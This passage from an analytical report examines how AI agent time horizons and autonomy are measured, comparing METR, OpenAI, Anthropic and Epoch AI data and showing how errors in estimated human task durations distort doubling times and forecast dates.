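If success hardly depends on length, a tiny change in success can move the 50% horizon a long way. Let $\beta$ be the drop in the log-odds of success for each tenfold increase in length. If the log-odds rise by $\delta$ at every length, the horizon is multiplied by

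$$10^{\delta/\beta}$$

A $\delta$ of 0.1 raises a 50% success rate to 52.5%. With the slope Mertens and colleagues found, 0.27 per tenfold increase in task length, this improvement more than doubles the horizon. On METR's tasks, GPT-5's slope is about 1.9 per tenfold increase (0.58 per doubling), and the same improvement lengthens its horizon by only 13%.

The quality standard has an equally large effect. The fitted success curve reaches 50% at about 100 hours if answers need only be just good enough to use, but at about 2.6 hours if they must be as good as an average worker's. Yet the overall success rate differs by only ten percentage points, 60% for the lower standard and 50% for the higher.

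Growth rates are also hard to interpret. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles every 2.7 months, compared with METR's seven, but success at a given task length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. In an April 2026 version of the study, which had fewer responses, they estimated a doubling time of 3.8 months but almost the same yearly gain in success, 8 to 11 points. They therefore prefer to report how success rates change for tasks of a fixed length, which is clearly the better measure for data like theirs.

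### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, found a large gap between work that can be checked quickly and work that can't. An agent that writes a program can run it and see within seconds whether it works, but nobody can check that quickly whether a new research question is worth pursuing.

Newsroom America reports that rapid growth continued on tasks with automatically checkable results. But when AI systems designed new evaluations, METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful, and the systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation result is hard to reconcile with the "borderline above the bar" rating that Claude Opus 5.5 received for designing evaluations, unless the bar was lower than the standard for an evaluation METR's staff would want to use.

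The time a task takes people is a poor predictor of how well AI does it compared with them. Cotra notes that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. These projects would take a person weeks or months, and the agents did better on them than expected from their measured time horizons, though not perfectly. Scoring a philosophical argument takes a person much less time than writing a compiler, but AI systems are still worse than people at scoring these arguments.

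Quick feedback helps an agent catch its own mistakes. In the earlier example, an agent that made an unrecoverable mistake on 2% of steps had a horizon of 34 steps. If automatic tests let it catch and fix 90% of its mistakes, only 0.2% of steps would end in an unrecoverable mistake, and the horizon would rise to about 350 steps. A task with a hundred checkable steps can then be easier for the agent than a task with ten uncheckable steps.

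Feedback also helps developers train AI systems. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is simplest when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checks are possible, and warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check.

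It is still uncertain how much of the gap comes from ease of checking. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched METR's transcripts for simple properties of tasks that might explain where AI systems do best, and found little or no support for any of them. The paper attributes this mostly to the limits of the data and the analysis. Almost all of METR's tasks have automatic scorers, so they provide little evidence about work without them.

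METR had earlier tried to measure some of these differences by rating its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make them more like difficult real work. Witkin points out that in METR's 2025 data, no AI system succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of tasks lasting a minute or longer. That figure is out of date, because the best systems are now far better, but it shows that METR's single horizon combined tasks on which AI systems performed very differently.

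### An order or a scale

Even if human time ranked every task correctly by difficulty, it might not measure how much harder one task is than another. Similarly, finishing positions in a race show who came first but not by how much.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that this undermines any claim about how fast AI is improving. Such a claim needs a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI because the available measures all measure something related to capability but not identical to it, so equal steps in the measure may reflect unequal steps in capability.

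The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example. On METR's chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is as tall as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though it takes much less improvement.

One response is to plot ability directly, as Nguyen and Fithian did with their estimates of $\alpha_j$, which have no unit. After they shifted and stretched these estimates to fit METR's axis, the estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good graph of ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

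But ability in this sense is also partly a convention. Two improvements count as equal if they add the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task. One could stretch one end of the ability scale and adjust the formula to compensate, and every prediction would stay the same. Data on which systems solve which tasks therefore can't show which scale of capability is the true one.

The best defense of measuring AI ability in human time is that people know what an hour is. A manager can compare "half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours" with a team's work, but can't do the same with an ability score of 2.3. That claim is also easy to test by giving the system new 12-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian compare the approach to the Lexile Framework, which describes children's reading ability by the difficulty of the texts they can understand.

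This reply works for claims about which tasks a system can do, but not for the claim that capability itself doubles every few months, because knowing what an hour is doesn't show that each doubling takes the same amount of progress. The argument that agents are becoming more autonomous depends mostly on ordering tasks correctly by difficulty, so Lewis's objection weakens it less than it weakens claims about the rate of growth.

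### Measures that avoid timing each task

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates how capable each AI system is and how difficult each benchmark is without using human times. It does this by applying item-response theory to scores from many benchmarks. The systems don't all need scores on the same benchmarks. If one system has scores on benchmarks A and B and another has scores on B and C, their results on B connect the two sets of scores.

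This lets the index include tests for which nobody has timed people, and errors in human durations don't affect it. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index gives up a unit people can interpret. A system that scores ten points more than another is better on the benchmarks overall, but the ten points don't show whether it can do a day's work or a week's. Lewis's objection also applies to the index, since ten points at the bottom of the scale may not represent the same improvement as ten at the top.

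METR has proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, for problems where the aim is to keep improving a score. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets, and the person does better on larger ones.

METR measured AI models' expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500, to cut the training time by 1%. METR then spent up to $10,000 on each of six AI models, including the cost of running experiments. Claude Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon was $3,300, the budget with which a person would cut the training time by about 1.3%. GPT-5.5's was $2,300, and the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress.

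The measure uses more information than a pass or a fail, and it includes the cost of computing, which the time horizon leaves out. It needs only one estimate of human effort for the whole problem, but the result depends heavily on that estimate. METR based it on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's estimates of the hours behind each contribution. For one contribution, the contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments, while the model estimated about seven hours from the short piece of code it produced.

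METR recalculated the horizons with other assumptions about the cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% cut | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The expenditure horizon is much more sensitive than the time horizon to a constant error in human effort. Raising the assumed human cost tenfold raises the expenditure horizon about 60-fold for GPT-5.5 and 120-fold for Opus 4.8. If every human duration in METR's task suite were ten times too long, the time horizons would be exactly ten times too long.

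The expenditure horizon also works only for problems with a score that improves fairly smoothly, so it can't be used for fixing a bug or designing an evaluation. Even a good score can mislead, since the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and rejected others because they were too closely fitted to the exact target. Once agents do better than people at every budget, the two curves no longer cross, so the expenditure horizon no longer exists.

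## Long tasks requested, long tasks completed and work done unaided

People who delegate their own tasks may correct the agent halfway through, give up on it, or start asking for different things. This casts doubt on the third premise, that the agent did the work unaided, and the fourth, that the trend doesn't come from changes in what people delegate.

### Four different durations

Suppose a developer gives an agent four tasks in a day.

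| Task | Human time | Outcome | Interventions | Agent's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a date bug | 30 minutes | succeeded | 0 | 4 minutes |
| Write a data import script | 2 hours | succeeded | 0 | 12 minutes |
| Add a settings page | 4 hours | succeeded | 3 | 50 minutes |
| Move payments to a new provider | 10 hours | failed | 5 | 3 hours |

The developer asked for 16.5 hours of human work. The agent ran for about four hours and completed 6.5 hours of that work, including 2.5 hours without intervention. If the failed task had been a 40-hour job, the amount requested would have nearly tripled with no change in the amount completed.

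People often confuse how long an agent runs with how long a person would take to do the same task, although METR warns that a time horizon isn't how long an agent can act alone. For example, in a January summary of its research on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) described METR's results as a rise in "the length of time over which AI models can work". METR attributes agents' speed largely to the fact that they take fewer actions than people, since they often write in one go code that a person would build up gradually.

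Running time is also easy to mistake for output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays", each equal to eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. Agents therefore ran for about 25 hours for each eight-hour day a person worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as "more than three days of research output". But those 25 hours could produce about 31 workdays of human work if the agents were ten times as fast as people and always succeeded, or nothing if they always failed.

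Epoch AI's estimates for the Codex repository cover only merged changes, including those that needed a dozen corrections, and exclude requests that never led to a merge.

### What people ask Codex to do

The Codex study by Johnston and colleagues measures requests. In May 2026, 80.6% of the individual users they sampled made at least one request that would take a person more than half an hour. For requests over an hour the share was 70.2%, up from 35.4% in December 2025, and for requests over eight hours it was 25.6%, up from 2.1%.

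GPT-5 mini made the estimates from transcripts from a random 0.1% of individual accounts, drawn only from people who let OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a post about the study, advises treating the thresholds as "directional rather than exact".

Johnston and colleagues checked the estimator on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the problems' difficulty ratings. Most estimates were longer than the solvers' times, as expected in a comparison with the fastest solvers. The check shows that the model can distinguish simple problems from complicated ones. But people solve contest problems in minutes or a few hours, so it can't show whether a request estimated at nine hours would take nine hours or five.

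Follow-up messages could also distort the estimates, because the model might estimate the whole conversation again each time the user adds one. If it did this often, later messages would be estimated to take at least as long as the first. That probably isn't common, since the first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour of work.

This pattern also suggests that people ask Codex for something large, then send narrower requests to refine it. Some of those refinements are probably corrections, in which case Codex did not complete the large request unaided.

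### Counting users instead of requests

A user counts towards the 25.6% after making a single request over eight hours in the month, so people who use Codex more are more likely to count. If each request has a probability $q$ of exceeding eight hours, a user who makes $n$ requests has a probability

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

of making at least one. With $q = 2\%$, a user who makes 14 requests has a 25% chance, and one who makes 28 has a 43% chance. The share of users could therefore rise from 25% to 43% without any change in the kind of tasks people request. Heavy use is common with tools like this. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its own coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

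Comparing the two thresholds gives a rough test of whether heavier use explains the whole rise. If users were all alike, a share $s$ would imply an average of $-\ln(1-s)$ such requests per user. That average would have grown 2.8-fold for requests over an hour, from 0.44 to 1.21, and 14-fold for requests over eight hours, from 0.021 to 0.30. Heavier use alone would multiply both averages by the same factor. A 2.8-fold rise would have taken the eight-hour share from 2.1% to only about 6%.

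Users vary, and almost a fifth of those sampled in May made no request over half an hour all month. When a few people make most of the requests, extra requests often come from users already counted, so raising the share takes more requests. In one model (a gamma distribution with shape 0.3), the busiest tenth of users make about half of the requests, and the two factors become 17 and 23. These are close enough for heavier use to explain most of the rise, but only if the average user made around 20 times as many requests in May as in December. That seems unlikely, so the requests themselves probably did get longer. Publishing the share of requests over eight hours for each month would answer the question much more directly.

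Requested tasks could be getting longer because the mix of users is changing. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with the fastest growth among people who aren't developers. A developer who knows the code might ask for one function, while someone who can't program might ask for an entire booking website. The website is a much longer task, but the request doesn't show whether Codex completed it.

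Long requests are still some evidence about the agent. People would presumably stop asking for a day's work if they kept getting back something useless, and the practice probably wouldn't spread so quickly if it never worked. The evidence would be stronger if the same people made long requests month after month. A newcomer who tries one huge request and never returns counts just as much in the 25.6% as someone who keeps making them.

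Errors in the estimates also inflate the share of very long requests. Suppose the median request takes 20 minutes, the durations are log-normal and 1% of requests really take more than eight hours. If the estimator's errors are as large as the noise METR found in single timings, it will put about 2.2% of requests over eight hours, because far more requests fall below that threshold than above it and so more are wrongly moved over it than under it. For a user with 14 requests, the errors double the chance that at least one is counted as over eight hours, from 13% to 26%. More than half of the requests counted as over eight hours are really shorter.

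Constant noise would affect December and May alike, so it can't explain the rise by itself. But someone who makes more requests has more chances of a large overestimate. Compression would have the opposite effect, pulling the estimates of truly long requests below the threshold. Johnston and colleagues describe using one model and one prompt, so estimator drift is less of a concern than if they had changed models during the study.

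### Success on research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has also tried to measure whether agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them. For the September report, it used a separate AI classifier agent to judge whether each task succeeded and whether a person intervened. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and counted only those whose outcome the classifier could determine.

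Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the report involved at least one intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", including on tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as working "under human direction", so its success on such tasks doesn't imply that it worked autonomously for days.

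In November, OpenAI published a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), with figures for success without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

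These figures are much better evidence of autonomy than the Codex ones, because a task counts only if the agent completed it without human intervention. By October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March.

The September and November figures have different denominators. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks of four to eight hours, complete 35 alone and complete another 40 after a researcher helps. The unaided success rate is 35%, the overall success rate is 75%, and 53% of the successes involved intervention. (OpenAI updated its method between the two reports, so one can't combine its actual figures like this.)

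Counting every task that an agent didn't complete unaided as a failure makes agents look worse than they are. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and on 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) contains the summary that agents "fail 75%" of the coding tasks, but that figure includes every task an agent completed after a researcher corrected it.

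An intervention does not show that the agent would have failed without it. A researcher might correct a mistake that the agent was about to notice, or step in to save ten minutes. The share of tasks that agents could have completed alone is therefore probably higher than the unaided success rate.

Other kinds of help don't show up as interventions. If an agent goes wrong and the researcher starts a new session with better instructions, the second attempt can count as an unaided success. People can also do some of the work in advance by writing detailed instructions, and the agent may then need no correction. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of weekly Codex users who invoked a "skill", a reusable set of instructions, rose from 5.4% to 26.6% between March and June 2026.

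### Uncertain outcomes and changing tasks

Excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes could greatly change the published rate of unaided success. Suppose the classifier labels 28 of 100 tasks as unaided successes, 32 as other clear outcomes and 40 as uncertain. The published rate would be 28 out of 60, or 47%. If all 40 uncertain tasks had failed, the true rate would be 28%, and if all had succeeded unaided, it would be 68%.

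The published rate is probably too high. Merged code is clear evidence that the agent succeeded, but a researcher who gives up may leave no evidence either way. Tasks with checkable results are also probably easier for agents, as METR's comparison of checkable and uncheckable work suggests. But some failures, such as a crashed training run, are as obvious as a merged change. Having people investigate a random sample of the uncertain tasks would show how large the error is.

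Chance is a less likely explanation for the increase. The September report left out any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Even if the two November figures for four-to-eight-hour tasks each came from only 50 independent sessions, the rise from 13% to 35% would be more than two and a half times its standard error.

A harder problem is that researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in capability. The September report shows that their use of agents was changing. Monitoring of training runs was among the uses that grew most between January and August, and it is also the kind of work on which agents did best.

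One can calculate how large the shift would have to be. Imagine that researchers delegate only monitoring, with 79% unaided success, and serving code, with 25%. If neither rate changes, every percentage point of tasks that moves from serving code to monitoring adds 0.54 points to the average. To raise the average by the 23 points reported for two-to-four-hour tasks,

$$\frac{23}{79-25} \approx 43\%$$

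of all tasks would have to move. A shift that large within seven months seems unlikely, though a smaller one could easily account for a few points of the increase.

Changing delegation could also hide progress. As agents improve, researchers may give them four-hour tasks that were previously too hard for agents. The average success rate could then stay flat even if agents improved at every task. Use at OpenAI was changing quickly. The median researcher's daily use in October was worth $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September, though OpenAI said that a move to more expensive models, among other things, could explain part of the increase.

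OpenAI could separate capability from task selection by giving the October agents a sample of tasks from March, with the original files and instructions. The tasks would stay the same, so any improvement would have to come from the agents. Tasks that depended on conversations with colleagues would be hard to recreate, but a few hundred self-contained ones might be enough.

OpenAI's figures also allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. Placing the two bands at their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and drawing the usual logistic curve through the two success rates gives a 50% success point of about 50 minutes for March and 2.2 hours for October. Both points are near or below the bottom of the shorter band, so the March figure in particular is only a rough extrapolation.

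For comparison, METR estimated early in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. That is more than five times the October figure, although the agents in OpenAI's data were newer. Part of the gap comes from counting every intervention as a failure. METR's tasks also include everything the agent needs, whereas a researcher may leave out something the agent had no way to know. An agent with a 12-hour horizon on a benchmark can therefore still need help with half of the two-hour tasks in an office.

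### A horizon of 19 hours on Claude.ai

Anthropic's results differ from METR's in the opposite direction. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic had Claude estimate how long a person would need to do the tasks in a million Claude.ai conversations and a million transcripts from its API, which businesses mostly use to build Claude into their own software. Claude also judged whether each task succeeded. Anthropic averaged the results by occupational task and fitted a line relating success to estimated human time.

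The line reaches 50% success at about 3.5 hours for the API and about 19 hours for Claude.ai. Most of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which METR measured a time horizon of about two hours. Anthropic suggests that the gap arises because users choose tasks they expect Claude to complete, and because they can split a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way.

Task selection could easily explain the API result. In METR's GPT-5 example, the agent always completed a third of the tasks near its horizon, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose users learn which tasks always fail and stop delegating them. If the mixed tasks succeed half the time, the success rate rises from 50% to

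$$\frac{1 + 0.5}{2} = 75\%$$

with no change in the AI system. If the same thing happened to the odds of success at every task length, GPT-5's fitted curve would cross 50% at about 8.5 hours instead of 2 hours 17 minutes, nearly four times as long. That is more than enough to cover the gap between two hours and 3.5, but it falls well short of the gap between two hours and 19. To get there by selection alone, users would have to be better at picking tasks than in this example, or choose more carefully as tasks get longer. They may well do the latter, because a failed ten-hour task usually wastes more of their time than a failed ten-minute one.

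Splitting tasks into steps can have a larger effect. Take an eight-hour task with four two-hour parts, and suppose Claude has a 50% chance of completing each part. Working alone, it completes the whole task with probability $0.5^4$, or 6%. Now suppose a user checks each part and asks for up to two more attempts, with enough feedback to give each attempt a fresh 50% chance. The probability of completing a part rises to 87.5%, and the probability of completing the task rises to

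$$0.875^4 \approx 59\%$$

Claude's apparent horizon has risen from two hours to more than eight, although Claude has not become more capable. This is consistent with the difference between Anthropic's two samples. A person is present throughout a Claude.ai conversation, while much of the API traffic comes from software that may run with nobody watching. But the samples also contain different users and tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from feedback.

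If feedback is the main reason, 19 hours is a horizon for Claude and a user working together. That is useful to know, since most people use Claude this way, but it isn't evidence that Claude can do work alone that would take a person 19 hours.

The third possible explanation is that Claude grades its own work too generously. Appel and colleagues report that Claude rated 67% of the Claude.ai conversations as successful and that the average human time was 3.1 hours. If the fitted line is approximately straight, passing through that point and reaching 50% at 19 hours, the success rate drops by only about one percentage point per hour. If Claude's ratings were ten points too high at every length, the corrected line would reach 50% at about 9.6 hours, half the published figure. The ratings would have to be about 18 points too high to bring that figure down to METR's two hours.

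A model that judges success from a conversation could make an error of that size, since many users leave without saying whether the answer worked. But generous grading would affect both samples, so it doesn't by itself explain why the Claude.ai horizon is more than five times as long as the API one. Asking users a week later whether they had used the result would be a better test than asking a second AI model to grade the same conversations.

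The time estimates are another source of error. Claude's estimates were too long overall in Anthropic's check against recorded times, which would lengthen both horizons. But the estimates also assume a professional with all the relevant background, who would finish sooner than METR's contractors, and this would shorten the horizons. The API result is only 1.75 times METR's, and errors in the time estimates could produce a difference that large even without selection or feedback.

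### Measuring autonomy without human time

Human-equivalent time doesn't measure autonomy, so researchers can instead look directly at how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) did this for Claude Code, mostly using logs that can be analyzed without estimating how long a person would take.

| Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median run before Claude stops | steady at 40 to 55 seconds | over several months to February 2026 |
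| 99.9th percentile run | under 25 minutes to over 45 | late September 2025 to early January 2026 |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% to over 40% | users with under 50 sessions, and after 750 |
| Turns that users interrupt | about 5% to 9% | users with around 10 sessions, and experienced users |
| Interventions per session among Anthropic staff | 5.4 to 3.3 | August to December 2025 |

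A run, or turn, begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Run length depends heavily on speed, though it seems the most natural measure of working alone. Anthropic notes that a fast mode for Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If a 45-minute run were spent entirely on generating output, the same work would take 18 minutes in fast mode, and the agent would seem less autonomous. A slow agent that goes in circles would seem more autonomous because its runs last longer.

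The longest runs grew smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic reasonably infers that capability wasn't the only cause, and suggests that users also came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work. After mid-January the longest runs shortened somewhat, while the number of users doubled in about a month. New users and the return to ordinary work after the holidays are more likely explanations than a drop in Claude's capability.

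Anthropic also argues that people give agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. It contrasts the 99.9th percentile run, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, and the difference between them is weak evidence for its argument. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the longest runs may already be on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

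The better support is that between August and December, Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's most difficult tasks doubled while interventions per session fell. Fewer interventions alone could mean that people had stopped paying attention, but then success would probably not have risen. However, the users were Anthropic's own staff, and Claude judged both the difficulty and the success of the tasks. Interventions per session would also fall if people began using a new session for each task, even if they corrected Claude just as often.

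Approval rates reflect what users permit more than what the agent can do. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval comes from people turning off prompts they find annoying. Experienced users also interrupt more often. Someone who approves every command has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong, so a higher interruption rate can accompany greater autonomy.

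Users often interrupt Claude for reasons other than to correct it. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user provided missing technical context or corrections, and in 5% the user changed the requirements. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help to continue alone. Counting every interruption as a failure of autonomy would overstate how often the agent needed redirecting.

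An agent can also give up autonomy by asking for help. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). A model trained to ask fewer questions would run longer but might build the wrong thing more often, so run length is hard to interpret without a measure of success.

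Data from Anthropic's API show that long, difficult work tends to get less supervision. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of actions on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Claude made these judgements and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true percentages are probably lower. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. The 67% figure may therefore reflect the supervisors' patience as much as the agent's reliability.

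Agents can also be very autonomous on work that would take a person almost no time. Anthropic scored agents from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more independence from human instructions. Agents that automatically sent meeting reminders, which a person can do in a minute or two, worked without anybody watching and scored 7.6. Agents that deployed bug fixes to live web applications, which may take a person an hour to do safely, scored 4.8.

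## How errors in task time carry into growth rates and forecast dates

Forecasts of when agents will manage a month's work usually start from the best current time horizon and extend its past growth. If the horizon is $h_0$ now and doubles every $D$ months, it reaches a target $H$ after

$$T = D\,\log_2\frac{H}{h_0}$$

months. From 12 hours, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would take 13.7 months to reach 167 hours, which METR counts as a month's work. Wrong task durations can distort $h_0$, $D$ or both, and some kinds of error matter much more than others.

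### The current doubling time

Kwa and colleagues' doubling time of about seven months covers 2019 to 2025, and growth sped up during that period. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of results from METR's current task suite, gives about four months for systems released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those released in 2025 alone. If horizons double every 3.5 months, they grow roughly tenfold a year.

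METR's November 2026 update found that growth was still exponential on tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart before the update. Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and diagnostics for the new horizons, and conclude that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A doubling time of 3.6 months is within the range of these recent estimates and is precise enough to work out the effect of an error in task time.

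### Durations that are wrong by a constant factor

Suppose every recorded duration is $c$ times the true one. A system that succeeds on half of true eight-hour tasks will then succeed on half of the tasks labelled $8c$ hours, so its measured horizon $\hat h$ is also $c$ times the true one:

$$\log_2 \hat h = \log_2 h + \log_2 c$$

If every task time is wrong by the same factor $c$, every system's point on a logarithmic chart shifts by the same amount. The trend line moves up or down but keeps its slope, so the doubling time $D$ is still correct. The forecast date moves by $D\log_2 c$.

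As an illustration, take $c = 2.3$ and $D = 3.6$ months. The shift is

$$3.6 \times \log_2 2.3 \approx 4.3 \text{ months}$$

A measured horizon of 12 hours would really be 5.2 hours, and a month-long horizon would be 18.0 months away instead of 13.7.

The same proportional error in every task time shifts the forecast date less when growth is faster. If every duration were ten times too long, the forecast would be 23 months too early with a seven-month doubling time and 12 months too early with a 3.6-month one.

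The error also cancels if the target has the same bias. Horizons in contractor time need no correction if the forecast is for tasks that would take METR's contractors 167 hours, but they do if it is for a month of an experienced maintainer's work. On METR's own issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and a gap of that size would delay the forecast by 8 to 15 months. The gap is probably smaller on self-contained tasks, but a forecaster who doesn't specify the worker could still make a larger error than any in METR's timings.

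### Compressed durations

Compression makes estimates grow more slowly than the true durations. A simple version is $\hat t = k\,t^{\,b}$, where $b$ is less than 1. The measured horizon is then $k\,h^b$, and

$$\log_2 \hat h = \log_2 k + b\,\log_2 h$$

Each doubling of the true horizon adds only $b$ doublings to the measured horizon, so a true doubling time of $D$ is measured as $D/b$. With illustrative values of $b = 0.7$ and $D = 3.6$ months, the measured doubling time is 5.1 months.

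This distorts a forecast more than a constant error does. If the estimates are right for one-hour tasks, the measured horizon is only 7 hours when the true horizon is 16. A forecaster who extends the measured trend to 167 hours would put that horizon 24 months away, when it is actually 12 months away. Converting the 167-hour target to the estimator's scale, where it is only 36 hours, would correct the date, but the conversion requires knowing $b$.

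Durations can also be stretched instead of compressed. In the earlier SWE-bench example, the horizon rose fourfold in contractors' time but 15-fold in annotators' time. This corresponds to a $b$ of about 1.95 and halves the measured doubling time.

METR's tasks cover such a wide range of lengths that even an error that varies with length should have little effect on its long-run trend, as METR argues in its note on limitations. METR puts the range at roughly a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks were labelled at twice their true length and the shortest were correct, the measured rise would be 14.3 doublings, and a true doubling time of 7 months would be measured as 6.5 months. A $b$ of 0.7 over the whole range would require a much larger error, with the durations at one end off by a factor of 16 relative to those at the other.

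The argument is weaker over a single year. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon doubles 3.3 times in a year. If it moved in that time from correctly labelled tasks to tasks labelled at twice their true length, the measured rise would be 4.3 doublings, and the doubling time would appear to be 2.8 months. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has given a similar warning, according to METR's note. Most of the longer tasks have no timed baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

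### Estimator drift

Drift adds to the growth rate directly. If a newer estimator gives unchanged tasks durations $g$ times as long each year, the number of doublings measured per year is

$$\frac{12}{\hat D} = \frac{12}{D} + \log_2 g$$

with $D$ in months. Consider an illustrative case in which users' requests don't change at all but the estimates rise 1.5-fold a year. The term $12/D$ is zero and $\log_2 1.5$ is 0.585, so the requests seem to double in length about every 20 months.

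Drift of this size matters most when true growth is slow. It would make a true doubling time of 7 months appear as 5.2 months, and one of 3.6 months appear as 3.1. If users were delegating tasks only slightly longer than last year's, a developer could report steady growth that came mostly from drift in the estimator.

Drift in the time estimates mainly affects delegated tasks, since benchmark tasks can keep the durations they were first assigned. Running the new estimator on all the old requests turns drift into a constant error, which does not change the growth rate.

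### Random errors in timed durations

Random errors in task durations distort an AI system's fitted success curve even though some durations come out too long and others too short. The tasks recorded at 16 hours include some that really take eight but were done by a slow contractor. The system succeeds on those more often than on tasks that really take 16 hours, so its fitted curve falls too slowly as the recorded durations get longer.

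Let $m$ be the average task length in the suite (the geometric mean), and let $r$ be the reliability of the recorded durations. Reliability is the share of the variance in their logarithms that comes from real differences between tasks. The rest is noise. If task lengths and errors are both log-normal, tasks recorded at $\hat t$ have a typical true length of

$$m\left(\frac{\hat t}{m}\right)^{r}$$

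which is closer to the average than the label is. The fitted curve crosses 50% at the label whose typical true length equals the system's true horizon. Solving for that label gives

$$\hat h = m\left(\frac{h}{m}\right)^{1/r}$$

For an illustration, let the average task take 30 minutes, the true horizon be eight hours and the reliability be 90%. Eight hours is 16 times the average, so

$$\hat h = 0.5 \times 16^{1/0.9} \approx 10.9 \text{ hours}$$

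The measured horizon is about 11 hours, over a third too long.

A reliability of 90% is plausible for a moderately varied set of tasks. METR's single timings have a noise variance of about 0.61 in natural logarithms, so 90% reliability would require the recorded durations to have a total variance of about 6.1. A typical task would then differ from the average by a factor of 12.

The same noise would leave a 30-minute horizon unchanged but make a five-minute horizon look shorter, because it pushes the 50% point further from the average task length, whether that point is above or below the average. Growth therefore looks faster than it is. In this model, the measured doubling time is $rD$, or 3.2 months instead of 3.6.

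Noise affects 80% horizons differently because the flatter curve moves the 80% point further below the 50% point. For a system with a 50% horizon of 30 minutes and a slope like GPT-5's, the 80% horizon should be about 5.7 minutes, but the noise above would reduce the estimate to about 4.2 minutes. For a system with an eight-hour horizon, the overestimate of the 50% point roughly cancels this effect.

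### Shrunken estimates are different from noisy timings

A model that estimates durations from incomplete information also makes errors, but these errors don't necessarily lengthen the time horizon. Noise in timing multiplies the true duration by a random factor, so recorded durations vary more than true ones, while sensible estimates from limited information vary less.

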